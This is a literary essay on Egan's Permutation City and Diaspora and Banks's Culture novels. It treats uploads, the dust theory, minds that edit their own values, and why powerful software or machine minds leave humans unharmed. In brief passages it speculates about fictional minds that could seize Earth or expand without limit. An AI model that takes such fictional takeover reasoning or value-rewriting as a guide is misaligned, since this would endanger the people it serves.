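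Every Copy has a command for shutting itself down, which Egan calls baling out. International software standards require the command, for reasons unrelated to the rights of Copies. Nearly all Copies are of people who were very old or terminally ill and had no other way to go on living. Even so, 15 percent bale out, usually within hours of waking. So far, every Copy of a young, healthy person has baled out. Such a Copy knows that the original is still outside, with the body, the apartment and the lover that the Copy remembers as its own.

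Durham's first four Copies of himself all quit within fifteen minutes. Before waking the fifth, he disables the command that let them quit. The Copy is horrified, because he knows he could never have done this to another person. The two men share every memory up to the scan, and presumably every value, but Durham no longer has to fear the Copy's future. His scruples about other people somehow don't extend to a duplicate of himself. Copying someone's values perfectly therefore does not guarantee that the original and the copy will treat each other well.

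### The dust theory

The trapped Copy agrees to a series of experiments with Durham. In each trial, the Copy counts to ten while Durham changes how the computer calculates him. At first the computer produces a full description of his brain less and less often, until it does so only once every ten seconds. Then it calculates his moments out of order, first backward and eventually in a random shuffle. In the last series, it splits him into pieces and assigns the pieces and moments at random to as many as a thousand groups of processors around the world. The Copy is nervous, but he notices no difference as he counts in his sunny room.

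He decides that the whole universe works this way. His argument, the *dust theory*, has six steps:

1. A Copy is conscious, and its experience depends on a pattern of information, whatever machine carries the pattern.
2. Chopping up that pattern, shuffling it in time and scattering it in space makes no difference to the experience.
3. So the pattern alone holds the experience together. The order of events in the outside world, and the cause and effect between them, are irrelevant.
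4. A large enough collection of random events contains every such pattern by chance, if the events can count in any order. These events are the "dust".
5. A block of marble contains a statue only in the trivial sense that a sculptor could find one there. A pattern that includes an observer doesn't need anyone to find it, because the observer inside experiences it.
6. So every possible conscious being, together with a world around it, already exists in the dust. Our universe is one arrangement among many.

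If this is right, a Copy doesn't need a computer to go on living. Whatever happens to the machine, the Copy's next moment exists somewhere in the dust. Durham can therefore sell eternity for two million ecus (the novel's European currency), far less than the hardware would cost.

The flesh-and-blood Durham of 2045 is the theory's first critic. He objects that nobody could ever observe these other worlds, and asks what has happened to the leftover events, since a random collection should not fit together so neatly. The Copy has no good answer to the first objection, but replies to the second that the leftovers are all around them, as the randomness physicists find at the quantum level.

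In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions that he put on his website in 2007, Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing. The program settles the Copy's final state in advance, so he was always going to remember counting to ten. An online critique, *Dust: why I don't believe it*, objects that a computer couldn't calculate that final state, including the memories, without first going through the states that produce them. Egan concedes this too. He suggests that the computer could have calculated the middle states in a disguised encoding, but says he left that out because the idea was already complicated enough.

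The third step is the most doubtful. In the experiments, a computer following a program produced every scattered state. Random events that happened to match those states would have no such source. Someone could agree that the shuffling makes no difference and still insist that some process has to produce the states. Egan answers that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. That is a respectable position, but the theory depends on it and the experiments can't establish it.

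Egan takes the theory "not very seriously", although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects that the world is too orderly. Observers need some order to have a lasting sense of their own existence, but much less than people find. If every arrangement of the dust that contains observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber observers in a lawful universe by billions to one. Geoff Smith's *Re: Permutation City* (2000) had made much the same argument seven years earlier on the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technological optimists. The argument assumes that people should expect to live in the most common kind of world, and it can only make the theory improbable. But it gives even someone who accepts all six steps a reason to doubt the theory.

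### Elysium

Durham believes in the dust because of his memories. He says that he has been a Copy many times, and that each time someone shut him down, he woke in a life with another explanation for what he remembered. In his current life, the explanation is mental illness. He designs Elysium, the refuge he is selling to the Copies, to give himself a past that nobody can explain away.

Elysium runs on a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, based only on each cell's own state and the states of its neighbors. Durham's grid has six dimensions and grows forever, so its inhabitants never run out of computing power. He starts it in a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state that the rule could not have produced from any earlier one. He reasons that if he can later trace his history back to that state, he will have found the only possible explanation of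 how he came to be there.

The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out a flaw in this plan, and Egan added the point to his website in 2009. According to a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill, an automaton has Garden-of-Eden states if and only if two different states can lead to the same next state. Durham might therefore trace his history back to a point with two possible pasts and have no way to tell which was his.

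Durham fills Elysium with duplicates of his customers, a Copy of himself, a Copy of Maria and an enormous city. The flesh-and-blood Durham then kills himself. Nothing changes on Earth, where the original Maria goes on with her life. In terms of the three fates, Elysium absorbs a few rich people, who were already software, and leaves the rest of humanity alone. Maria's Copy wakes up cut off from everyone she knew and, like the first Copy, feels buried alive.

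### Peer and the exoself

Peer starts out as David Hawthorne, a marketing executive who dies in a climbing accident at forty-six. He had expected to become a Copy in the distant future, when he would be rich or computing would be cheap. Instead he wakes up in what he calls the virtual slums, four years out of date and too poor to keep pace with the world. He is about to bale out when Kate, a computer artist, calls to welcome him. She shows him the clubs and the landscapes she has built, but he can't stop believing that only the world outside is real.

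Kate offers Hawthorne a program that will remove the belief. It makes trial changes to the strengths of the connections in his simulated brain, testing and discarding billions of short-lived, simplified versions of the brain, until it finds the smallest change that works. Hawthorne calls this a do-it-yourself lobotomy. They argue for hours, and then he runs the program. Afterward he feels compelled to take a new name.

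After that first change, Peer goes on to delete his jealousy, his vanity and his tendency to depression and guilt. Within a few days of his own time he can be a bodiless student of Sumerian archaeology, then a gourmet, then a karate expert. His *exoself* keeps such changes in place. It is nonconscious supervisory software that can adjust any part of the model of his brain and body. Before he climbs down an endless skyscraper, he removes every desire for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, and sets the exoself to keep those desires from returning. He also gives himself memories of having climbed forever. When Kate interrupts him after seven minutes, he is happier than he can imagine being anywhere else.

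At this stage, a core of Peer's values, tastes and emotional responses has survived all his edits. He tells Kate that he doesn't want equanimity, because "equanimity is death". Kate pays the architect of Durham's city to hide a duplicate of her in the inefficiencies of its software, and Peer has himself duplicated too, because he can't stand the idea of a Kate whose life he has no part in.

In Elysium, Peer has eternity to fill and now lets his exoself give him new passions, which Egan calls "prosthetic interests", at random. For one long stretch he is absorbed in turning table legs on a lathe, until the exoself gives him another passion. Yudkowsky later used him as an example when writing about what makes a very long life worth living.

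In *Attempting Immortality*, published in Science Fiction Studies, Farnell (2000) follows Peer to the end of the book, where Peer gives up the idea that one real person lies behind all his changes. He becomes a series of people linked only by a thread of memory, and he wants to make a whole nation out of fragments of himself.

Peer's passions are recognizably human, and someone watching him at the lathe might take him for an ordinary enthusiast. But he has no reason of his own to care about table legs, and he wouldn't mind losing interest in them tomorrow. Curiosity and play survive in him as activities, but other people have almost disappeared from his life. Egan writes from Peer's point of view and doesn't condemn him, so readers have to decide whether his contentment makes up for what he has lost.

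### The Lambertians and the fall of Elysium

The planet Maria designs belongs to the *Autoverse*, a toy universe with its own physics. The Autoverse is another cellular automaton, in which each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Its simple rules produce thirty-two kinds of atoms and a chemistry rich enough for a bacterium, which the Autoverse's inventor, Max Lambert, took twelve years to build. For sixteen years, enthusiasts fail to make this bacterium adapt by natural selection. Then Maria feeds it a slightly altered sugar that it can take in but not fully digest. One strain develops a modified enzyme, thrives on the altered sugar, and can no longer live on the original.

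Durham offers Maria thirty thousand dollars to design a planet where such bacteria could evolve into higher forms of life. She treats the project as a thought experiment, since a computer able to run it would have to be far bigger than the planet, and tells herself that it at least does no harm. But Elysium has unlimited computing power, and Durham wants aliens there to give Copies who are shut in together forever something to explore. Life on Planet Lambert evolves into swarms of insect-like creatures that think collectively, somewhat like computers working in parallel.

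The Lambertians' minds evolved by natural selection to suit their own world, so their goals came from neither a brain scan nor a programmer. Egan's characters warn one another that any account of the Lambertians' thoughts in human terms would be false.

The Elysians nevertheless decide to tell the Lambertians about their creator. Two gaps in Maria's design might have supported the claim. Stars in the Autoverse can't make new elements, so she had to put all thirty-two kinds of atoms into the original gas cloud, and she had to place the first living cells on the planet by hand. But the Lambertians have worked out theories that explain their world without a creator, and they consider the limitless universe the Elysians describe impossible.

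This rejection can do harm even though the Autoverse is only a program running on Elysium's grid. Under the dust theory, a world is real because its inhabitants' experiences fit together, no matter whose computer it seems to be running on. The Elysians and the Lambertians now have rival accounts of the same events, which the Elysians explain as a grid simulating a planet and the Lambertians as a planet obeying its own laws.

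The Lambertians' account is the more coherent of the two because it explains everything they can observe without a maker. Their laws begin to override the rules of the grid, which stops growing and decays. The Lambertians destroy Elysium without meaning any harm or ever believing it exists, and some of the Elysians flee into a new Garden-of-Eden configuration.

In *Re: Permutation City*, a post to the extropians' list, Hal Finney (2000) agreed with another reader that this "takeover of reality" had problems. Egan admits that it contradicts the pure dust theory, in which any arrangement that contains observers should persist. Under that theory, Elysium should have survived alongside the Autoverse, each in its own arrangement of the dust. He wrote the ending to dramatize his feeling that the universe is more coherent than the theory requires, and that some deeper principle the Elysians don't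 understand must be at work. He calls the attempt "not very rigorous". The Lambertians' victory therefore follows from a law of nature that he invented for the ending, and is no evidence that evolved minds would displace uploads elsewhere.

Egan's biggest regret about the book is that he let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse without considering what this would involve. Getting from microbes to minds would mean billions of sentient creatures living, struggling and dying along the way, and he now thinks that anyone who did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt". He applies this to real research as well, writing that if the first AI came from breeding and killing sentient programs, it would have every right to despise its creators. In the novel, the Lambertians don't blame their creators because they don't believe they have any.

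### Farnell's reading

Farnell sees the novel as a contest between two ways of making digital minds. The Copies represent AI, in which programmers imitate human intelligence from the top down. The Lambertians represent artificial life, in which simple parts and rules give rise to complex behavior that nobody designed. Farnell thinks that Egan sides with artificial life, and that the Lambertians prevail because they have real bodies that act on their world and help shape it, while Copies live among illusions they can't affect.

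Much in the novel supports the contrast. Maria calls Copies a cheat and a mess because each part of a Copy's body follows its own makeshift rules, whereas everything in the Autoverse follows from one set of laws. Durham's Copy kicks a neighbor's door as hard as he can and can't mark the paint. Farnell is also right about the irony of the ending, in which the Elysians arrive as creators but the Lambertians see them only as misguided aliens who falsely believe in infinity.

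Farnell's explanation of why Copies fail is less convincing. He argues that digital processing can't reproduce human thought, which depends on having a body. But the Lambertians are digital too, since every atom in them is a pattern of whole numbers on a grid. If the argument ruled out Copies, it would rule out Lambertians as well. Copies also don't fit easily under top-down AI, because the most important part of a Copy is a neuron-by-neuron model of a particular brain, and nobody programmed its thoughts. Egan's later explanation of the ending supports half of Farnell's case, since it treats the coherence of a world's laws as decisive but has nothing to do with bodies.

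Farnell is more persuasive on immortality, and points out that Peer, Thomas and Durham each end up looking for something like death. The uploads can't solve this problem with their values alone, because human values developed in creatures that live for decades. The Elysians have to make those values last forever or replace them.

### Can a Copy keep its values?

Thomas has much the same tools as Peer, who has deleted his tendency to guilt and is happy. But Thomas refuses to edit his conscience, so it survives, and he is miserable. In his youth he killed a woman named Anna and was never caught. As a Copy he could drink a glass of "Confidence and Optimism" that adjusts his simulated brain, but he pours it on the carpet. In Elysium, he relives the crime over and over and cuts a mark into his skin each time, though the skin always heals.

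A Copy's inherited values guide only its first edit, because the person who results then chooses the next one. Hawthorne was horrified by even the smallest change to his own brain, and it seems very unlikely that he would have agreed to let software pick his passions. By the time that choice came up, Peer was making it, and he had already removed most of what might have held him back. The program Kate gave him kept the first step as small as possible, but nothing limited how much he could change over many steps.

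Some uploads in *Permutation City* drift less. Maria's Copy keeps her human form and her attachment to her family, and when Kate ran the program on herself, it found nothing to change. A copied mind can apparently keep human values for as long as it wants to, but it can also edit that wish. Three years later, in *Diaspora*, Egan gave his characters software to keep their values stable.

Durham faces the same choice at the end of the novel. After twenty-five lives he has had enough, and wants to stay behind and die with Elysium. He then rebuilds himself as someone willing to go on. Maria can't tell whether he has made himself stronger, or has died and left behind a stranger with his memories.

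## Greg Egan's Diaspora (1997)

*Diaspora* begins nine centuries after most of humanity became software. The software people live at peace with the remaining biological humans until two distant stars collide and a burst of gamma rays causes a mass extinction on Earth. Some of the software people try to save the biological humans, many of whom don't believe them. Afterward, the software people set out to learn why the stars collided, and their search takes them through space and finally into other universes.

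### Three branches of humanity

*Fleshers* have biological bodies. Some, the statics, keep the genes evolution gave them. The others have edited theirs to resist disease, live longer, think better or breathe underwater. The ancestors of one group, the dream apes, bred out speech and some higher brain functions in the hope of living innocently with nature. By 2975 the varieties differ so much that they struggle to understand each other, and no global civilization is possible. In Atlanta, a community of *bridgers* is trying to close the gaps. Its members alter their own minds to form a chain of intermediate types between one variety and the next.

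*Gleisners* are software minds in human-shaped robot bodies. Most live in the asteroid belt, and they seem to have agreed long ago to leave Earth to the fleshers. They think at flesher speed because they want to stay in touch with the physical world and consider people without bodies remote and self-absorbed.

*Citizens* are conscious software without bodies, and far outnumber the others. They live in computer-based communities called *polises*, after the Greek word for a city-state. Some are people who uploaded, mostly in a mass migration in the late twenty-first century called the *Introdus*. Others have always been software. Each polis has a charter stating its aims, and a citizen who comes to disagree with it can move to another polis. The citizens of Konishi, where the story begins, care mainly about mathematics and philosophy, and regard even simulated touch as a violation of autonomy.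 Those of Carter-Zimmerman study the physical universe. Those of Lokhande run slowly enough to watch continents drift.

Unlike the slow Copies in *Permutation City*, a citizen can think about 800 times faster than people of flesh and blood. The polises measure time in *tau*, each of which is one subjective second for a citizen running at full speed, or about 1.25 milliseconds of real time. When the novel opens, the polises have counted more than 23 trillion tau since 2065, which is about 741,000 years of subjective time in 910 calendar years.

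### How software grows a mind

*Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of the novel (Egan, 1997), follows the birth of a citizen who has no parents. Konishi's birth software, the *conceptory*, usually creates children for one to twenty parents, combining the parents' traits and wishes with chance. About once every trillion tau, or forty calendar years, it creates an orphan.

Orphans are experiments with new variations of the *mind seed*, which is something like a digital genome. The founders of Konishi translated the first seeds from human DNA by replacing the chemistry with small programs that had roughly the same effects, and some human variety disappeared in the process. Without new variations the citizens might stagnate, but a careless change could drive a child insane. The effects of a change are rarely predictable, because a seed contains fifteen million of these programs and they all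 interact. In most cases the only reliable test is to grow the seed in full, which amounts to creating the mind.

A mind seed has a billion fields, each containing one of 64 possible instruction codes. That makes six billion bits, about as much information as the human genome. The fields fall into three groups.

| Fields | What earlier minds have shown | Setting in an orphan |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Only one code leads to a working mind | The code that works |
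| Trait | Several codes are safe, with known effects on temperament, taste or fine structure | A safe code, at random |
| Indeterminate | Only one code has a known result | A random code in a thousand fields, the known code in the rest |

The conceptory places the seed in a block of computer memory called the womb, where other software carries out its instructions. The first instructions fill the memory with forty overlapping wave patterns, so that one place differs from another. Copies of the seed then spread through the memory, and each starts reading at a point that depends on its surroundings. Chemical gradients in an insect pupa similarly determine which part becomes the head and which the abdomen. After eight rounds, the womb contains a hundred trillion copies. Some send meaningless pulses through the half-built networks, while others keep the connections where pulses arrive together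 and remove the rest.

By the 200th round the orphan has two input channels, distant descendants of vision and hearing, and an innate bias toward finding the polis library. There it first finds a picture of a lion with the word for it, and it calls up the same picture until the novelty wears off. The balance between its drives to seek new things and to seek recurring patterns gets it browsing. By the 500th round it has ten thousand small detectors for particular words and images. By the 1,000th these have linked into concepts, so that a lion brings to mind cubs and antelope even when none are in view. By the 2,000th, when the orphan is about ten minutes old on a flesher's clock, the concepts compete to use the output channels, which feed back into the input, and the orphan hears itself think, "Lion chasing antelope."

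The orphan still has no idea that it exists, but it has a drive to find something that responds, and the library never does. After hopping around the solar system's data feeds, it reaches a public square in Konishi, where it meets three citizens named Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca. It copies their appearance and notices a fourth figure beside them. This is its own image, but the orphan takes it for another citizen whose movements are easy to predict. It names the fourth citizen Yatima, a name it takes from a library scene in which someone picks up an orphaned lion cub. Meanwhile it learns to predict the other three. At first it expects them to follow its own plans. When that keeps failing, it starts to model each of them as having separate thoughts and aims.

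The orphan becomes self-aware after a blunder. Blanca takes it to watch the gleisners nudge an asteroid that might hit Earth in three hundred thousand years. The orphan thinks the crowd expects the asteroid to jump about at random, as Blanca does in their games, so it flies ahead to show that the path is straight. Then a laser shifts the asteroid's course slightly. Inoshiro is furious. Gabriel asks the orphan why Inoshiro thinks Yatima did it, and the orphan replies that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks.

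Yatima is therefore the only citizen whose thoughts the orphan can know with certainty. Until now it has kept a separate model of Yatima's mind, as it does for the others. Because Yatima's beliefs are the orphan's own, the network replaces this model with links back to itself. On its 5,023rd check, the conceptory finds that the orphan meets every criterion for self-awareness. It gives Yatima a secret key that proves identity, along with control of the womb, which becomes Yatima's exoself. From then on, nobody else can alter Yatima's mind. Egan also stops calling the orphan "it" and switches to "ve", the gender-neutral pronoun he uses for most citizens.

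Until that check, the conceptory would have deleted the orphan at the first sign of dysfunction. After it, nobody can help a citizen without the citizen's consent. A citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too confused to authorize treatment or choose death. Konishi's citizens accept this risk for the sake of autonomy, and they instructed the conceptory to be cautious before the check. But the orphan was already begging Blanca to play when the conceptory could still have deleted it. Egan's later regret about the creatures that suffer and die in the Autoverse applies in a milder form to the failed orphans, whom the chapter passes over quickly.

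Yatima has no parents but inherits the drives to explore, find patterns and seek company from a mind design that goes back to human DNA. Friends then teach Yatima through games. Curiosity, play and an interest in other people therefore appear very early, though the chapter includes no test for kindness or fairness.

### How the fleshers die

Yatima grows up within a few calendar days. Yatima and Inoshiro then borrow two abandoned gleisner bodies and visit the bridgers in Atlanta, where the couple Orlando Venetti and Liana Zabini welcome them. Twenty-one years later, Karpal, a gleisner astronomer on the Moon, detects gravitational waves from a pair of neutron stars called Lac G-1. The stars are colliding seven million years earlier than astronomers had expected, and the gamma rays will reach Earth within four days. A citizen running at full speed could live through almost nine years in that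 time, but Yatima and Inoshiro have to slow down to flesher speed to talk to fleshers.

They go back to Atlanta and urge a conference of fleshers to upload, or at least to take shelter. Uploading means letting in machines the size of viruses, which take the body apart while they record the brain. Anyone who doubts that the recording would be the same person will think they are being asked to die. A static diplomat stirs up suspicion that the visitors have come to trick or force everyone into the polises. Many fleshers reject the advice, and others realize too late how urgent it is.

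The fleshers' suspicion is mistaken but understandable. Two strangers in borrowed bodies want them to accept an irreversible procedure at four days' notice, because of a signal detected on the Moon. The citizens have lived apart from them for centuries and have had little chance to earn their trust. The fleshers die because they don't believe an honest warning from software, unlike the researchers in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, who die because they believe what a machine shows them.

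The burst wrecks the atmosphere. The polises and the gleisners survive because their hardware can withstand radiation. For several years they search for fleshers who are slowly suffocating, starving or dying of poison, and offer to upload them. Liana dies. Orlando is mortally wounded, and according to Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a reader's notes on the book, Yatima scans him with the Introdus machines. Ellis (2014), in *Recovered Writing*, an essay on self-change in Egan's fiction, says that a few dying fleshers enter the polis without having given permission.

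Most of humanity therefore became software by consent, long before the novel begins. A natural disaster then killed most of those who had declined, a minority according to the SF Encyclopedia. If Ellis is right, the citizens used force only to save people who were dying. Of the three fates, *Diaspora* depicts absorption, ending in a catastrophe.

Absorption seems a better word than separation for what happens to humanity, since the citizens are either uploads or minds whose design derives from people. Not every reader would agree. LoPilato's *In Praise of the Info Dump*, an essay on hard science fiction, describes Yatima as an artificial intelligence and says the fleshers' extinction cuts Konishi off from humanity for good. Publishers Weekly's review of *Diaspora* also calls the citizens artificial intelligences. But Danny Reviews (2000) finds the characters "all recognisably human", while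 complaining that none of them comes to life. Absorption would still be no comfort to the fleshers in Atlanta, who knew they could become software and had chosen to stay as they were.

Egan doesn't regard leaving the body behind as a loss. In *An interview with David Conyers, from Albedo One Magazine* (2010), he sees nothing very strange or alienating in a sturdier body or a backup copy of one's mind. He compares people who gain them to someone who has moved from a country full of violence and untreated disease to one without either. Such a person would laugh at the suggestion that they should miss their "precious human frailty". This is a good defence of people who want these changes, but it doesn't settle what anyone owes to those who prefer to stay as they are. The novel treats the fleshers' deaths as a horror, never as an acceptable sacrifice for progress.

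### Why the citizens never attack

The citizens could have taken the Earth at any time in the past nine centuries, but they have left the fleshers alone. They have the same speed advantage as the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, and they control probes and satellites throughout the solar system.

Part of the explanation is that the fleshers have nothing the polis citizens need. Konishi's hardware lies two hundred meters under the Siberian tundra, with backups all over the solar system, and a complete copy of the Carter-Zimmerman polis is about ten centimeters long. By making computing power abundant, Egan removed the competition for computers that threatens the Copies in *Permutation City*.

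Computing takes few resources in *Diaspora*, but peace also depends on what the citizens happen to value, because a mind that wanted as much computing power as possible could always use another planet. The citizens don't want to spread. They look down on the gleisners' plans to settle other stars, and think only "bacteria with spaceships" would fill a galaxy when virtual worlds offer far more for a fraction of the resources.

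The rule that Egan builds into the deepest level of Konishi polis protects only citizens. No comparable rule would stop a citizen in a robot body from hurting a flesher, though Konishi's respect for autonomy might also make its citizens reluctant to harm outsiders.

Much of the peace looks like indifference. Before it becomes self-aware, the orphan finds live pictures of lions in East Africa, sees that they are frozen, and moves on. Fleshers must also look nearly frozen to a citizen at full speed. While the crowd waits for the laser to hit the asteroid, Inoshiro jokes with gleaming eyes that one slip would make the fleshers die in pain. Blanca replies dryly that there would be three hundred thousand years to try again. The gleisners, who live at flesher speed, do the work of protecting Earth.

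These reasons explain why a typical citizen would leave the fleshers alone, but not why every citizen does over 741,000 years of subjective history, when any of them can install new desires. One polis that wanted to expand could outgrow all the others, and Egan doesn't describe what would prevent it. His citizens show very little of the inherited aggression that Vinge feared in minds derived from humans. Abundance may have left them with nothing to fight over, but Egan never tests this, because the novel's disaster is astronomical.

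### Outlooks and the end of Inoshiro

Citizens can change their values with an *outlook*, nonconscious software that runs in the exoself and keeps adjusting the mind to maintain a chosen set of values and tastes. According to a passage Ellis quotes, most outlooks build on "ancestral reasons-to-be-cheerful" that linger in most citizens' minds. Some of Carter-Zimmerman's citizens later use outlooks to stay awake and joyful through a long spaceflight that most travelers spend in suspension.

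Yatima first tries an outlook at the urging of Inoshiro, who likes art and experiments and offers a temporary one for appreciating a particular artwork. Yatima hesitates, afraid of becoming someone else, but runs it. The clouds suddenly seem worth looking at, and Yatima's thoughts have a slightly different tone. When Yatima says, "I'm still myself. I think," Inoshiro answers, "Pity."

After the gamma-ray burst, Inoshiro can't bear what happened to the fleshers and installs, alone, an old outlook that teaches the futility of striving. Unlike the outlook for the artwork, it is self-affirming, so nobody who runs it can ever decide to give it up. Yatima asks Inoshiro to come along to Carter-Zimmerman, but Inoshiro no longer cares about the physical world or the people in it, whom they had both tried to save. Any argument Yatima offers will fail, because Inoshiro can only judge it by the outlook's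 own values. Yatima concludes that this is no longer Inoshiro.

Nobody can undo Inoshiro's choice of outlook, because the rule that protects new citizens from interference also protects Inoshiro's right to it. A friend who could remove the outlook could also rewrite anyone in Konishi.

Ellis analyzes the episode using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that persons differ from animals in having desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but wish not to want it. For Frankfurt, people have freedom of the will if they are free to have the will they want. Ellis concludes that Inoshiro used this freedom to choose the outlook, then lost the freedom by running it. Ellis compares the result to suicide and calls it foolhardy, but wavers over whether it was wrong.

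Frankfurt's definition doesn't clearly imply that Inoshiro has lost this freedom. Unlike the smoker, Inoshiro now has the will that Inoshiro wants. But Inoshiro has lost the ability to come to want a different one. If that ability is part of freedom, Ellis is right, but then any perfectly stable set of values would be a kind of captivity, however good the values were.

Peer, whose exoself picks his passions at random, shows how far an upload can drift when nothing holds its values in place. Inoshiro has the opposite problem, because the outlook preserves the values Inoshiro held while grieving and wanting the grief to stop. It erases the concern that sent Inoshiro back to Atlanta and prevents that concern from returning. The timing of such a choice matters as much as the values themselves, and Inoshiro's grief made it a very bad time to choose.

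According to LoPilato, many citizens react to the disaster as Inoshiro does, reprogramming themselves to value only pleasure and private pursuits. Yatima is dismayed and leaves Konishi. LoPilato compares the story to *Jane Eyre* and *Bleak House*, in which an orphan who at first doesn't know the rules of society eventually finds a place in it. The comparison works for the first chapter, which ends with Yatima's welcome into Konishi, but Yatima later outgrows that society.

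### Stopping, or going on with mathematics

Carter-Zimmerman launches a thousand copies of itself, citizens included, toward stars in every direction. On one planet they find a living carpet, a single folded molecule that weighs twenty-five thousand tons. On another, called Swift, the elements occur only in their heaviest stable forms. An older group of travelers, the Transmuters, altered the planet to leave a warning that a danger greater than Lac G-1 is coming and that the only escape leads out of the visible universe. Yatima follows the Transmuters' trail through many universes with Paolo, a son whom Orlando created after becoming a citizen.

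By this stage the travelers have few practical reasons to do anything. They don't have to work or age, and they can edit their desires. One of them, Hermann, has reinvented his personality so often since the Introdus that he calls himself his own great-great-grandchild. At the end of the journey, Paolo feels he has done what he wanted and chooses to stop existing, while Yatima chooses to go on and devote the time ahead to mathematics.

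*Diaspora* changed the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's mind about science fiction in 2008, after he had given up the genre in the 1990s for more "serious" writing. He describes the novel's central question as what people can and should want once they can alter their own values at will and no longer lack anything. In *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a 2022 interview with Nigel Warburton, he calls this the existentialists' question in its purest form. Existentialists hold that people are free to work out what they value and pursue it. Bodies, jobs and short lifespans limit that freedom in ordinary life, but very little limits it for a citizen. Toby Ord, another philosopher, also recommends the novel on Five Books.

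Warburton brings up the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued that in a perfect world the only worthwhile activity would be playing games. Schwitzgebel thinks Egan goes only part of the way toward this view. Mathematics resembles a game for Yatima, who doesn't need the results for anything. But Yatima can't change whether a theorem follows from its premises, whereas a player can change a game's rules to make it easier. This may be why mathematics suits someone with editable desires, since it is one of the few things they can't change to suit themselves.

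Schwitzgebel thinks Egan doesn't commit himself to any of the ways of life he portrays. Inoshiro finds permanent peace, Paolo ends his life and Yatima goes on living. Schwitzgebel expects most readers to see Inoshiro's choice as a mistake, but says there may be something to it. He is right that nobody in the novel proves the others wrong, but Egan doesn't treat the three alike. He shows Inoshiro's peace from outside, through a grieving friend. He gives Paolo's death much more dignity, and a reviewer on Worlds Without End found the ending moving and hoped to experience death as "completion" too. Above all, Egan tells most of the story through citizens who remain curious about the universe, and their curiosity leads them to the Transmuters' warning.

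Paolo and Inoshiro both give up striving, but Paolo does so after getting what he wanted, with his judgment intact and able to change his mind until the last moment. Inoshiro gives up that ability and goes on existing. If Egan ranks the two, he seems to think it better to end a life while still able to question it than to continue forever without that ability.

Yatima's passion for mathematics has no deeper justification than theirs. It grew from drives the conceptory installed and traits it picked at random, so its origin is hardly less arbitrary than a random choice by Peer's exoself. But Yatima has kept it through every change since childhood, without an outlook to lock it in place. At the end of the book, Yatima begins to search for whatever else has stayed the same since the womb.

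## Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and the Minds that run them

Unlike the software citizens of *Diaspora*, who leave biological humans alone, the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels live among humans and look after them. The novels give the period's fullest picture of machines as guardians. A Mind is a superintelligent machine that runs a starship or an artificial world. The Culture is the civilization that the Minds share with about thirty trillion people. It has no money, no laws and hardly any crime. Banks meant it as a utopia, though readers still argue about whether its humans are free. He attributes the Minds' decency more to the civilization that built them than to their intelligence.

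Banks explained the Culture most fully outside the novels, in the essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), which sets out its history, economy and politics. The novelist Ken MacLeod posted it for him on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him by email for a doctoral thesis, that he had invented the Culture in the 1970s to solve a problem with *Use of Weapons*. Its hero was a formidable soldier who had to be on the right side somehow, so Banks needed an employer that was basically good but willing to use such a man.

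### Life in the Culture

The Culture's humans are not from Earth. Seven or eight humanoid species formed the Culture about nine thousand years ago, when people living on ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that ruled them. Banks thought such a rebellion would be easier in space than on a planet. An army can surround a rebellious town, but a habitat may be able to move away, and a government that blows it up loses whatever it hoped to gain. The people inside also rely on one another to stay alive. He summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". In the novels, the Culture discovers Earth in 1977 and leaves it alone. Banks told David Conyers (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011) that Earth belongs to the control group in an experiment on whether interfering with other civilizations does any good.

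Most people in the Culture live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometers across that spin to produce gravity and a day of roughly 24 hours. By Banks's figures, the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with room for some 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion, more than twice the Culture's population. The Culture wouldn't take a planet apart to build them, since comets and other debris provide enough material. Machines far too simple to be conscious do the work that nobody enjoys. As in *Diaspora*, the intelligent machines don't need to take anything from the humans.

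Culture people have edited their genes heavily. They can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release drugs into their own blood by thinking about it. They usually live for three and a half to four centuries and then choose to die, because they think death gives shape to a life. Others choose biological immortality, have themselves copied into AIs, or go into Storage, a kind of suspended animation, until something interesting happens.

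Uploading is therefore available but out of fashion. The Culture has been through ages when people lived mostly in virtual worlds, and others when they redesigned themselves into new sub-species. Banks told Conyers that he had considered filling the books with such people, but decided that machines built from scratch would always be better at that kind of life. He thought humans would try everything and then mostly go back to being recognizably human. Of the three fates, the Culture has tried absorption and returned to guardianship. Banks offers little evidence that people would want to return, and Egan's citizens, with similar choices, show no wish to.

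### What Minds do and who designs them

A Mind controls its ship as a brain controls a body. The Mind of an Orbital runs transport, factories and communications for billions of people, and talks to them through portable terminals or through *avatars*, humanlike bodies it controls. The largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, carry millions of people and everything the Culture knows, so each one represents the whole civilization. They belong to Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other societies.

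*Excession* (1996) has more Minds in it than any other Culture novel. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) collects passages from it about how fast machines think. A drone, a floating robot of roughly human intelligence, can check all its systems, scan its surroundings and reflect on its situation in under two seconds. A month of waiting feels to it like a series of life sentences. Minds are much more capable, and they spend their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws, which they call the Land of Infinite Fun. They can become so absorbed that they forget the physical world exists, which is dangerous because someone there can still switch them off.

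For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed the new AIs. Banks says they work within "very broad parameters". They design each AI to want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and to find its own existence and thinking rewarding. These parameters don't include kindness, obedience or any liking for humans, so a mind could meet all of them and still be cruel. Banks thought it quite possible that AIs would agree to help the civilization that made them, and that suitable software could make this more likely, but he says little in the essay about why the Minds are good to people.

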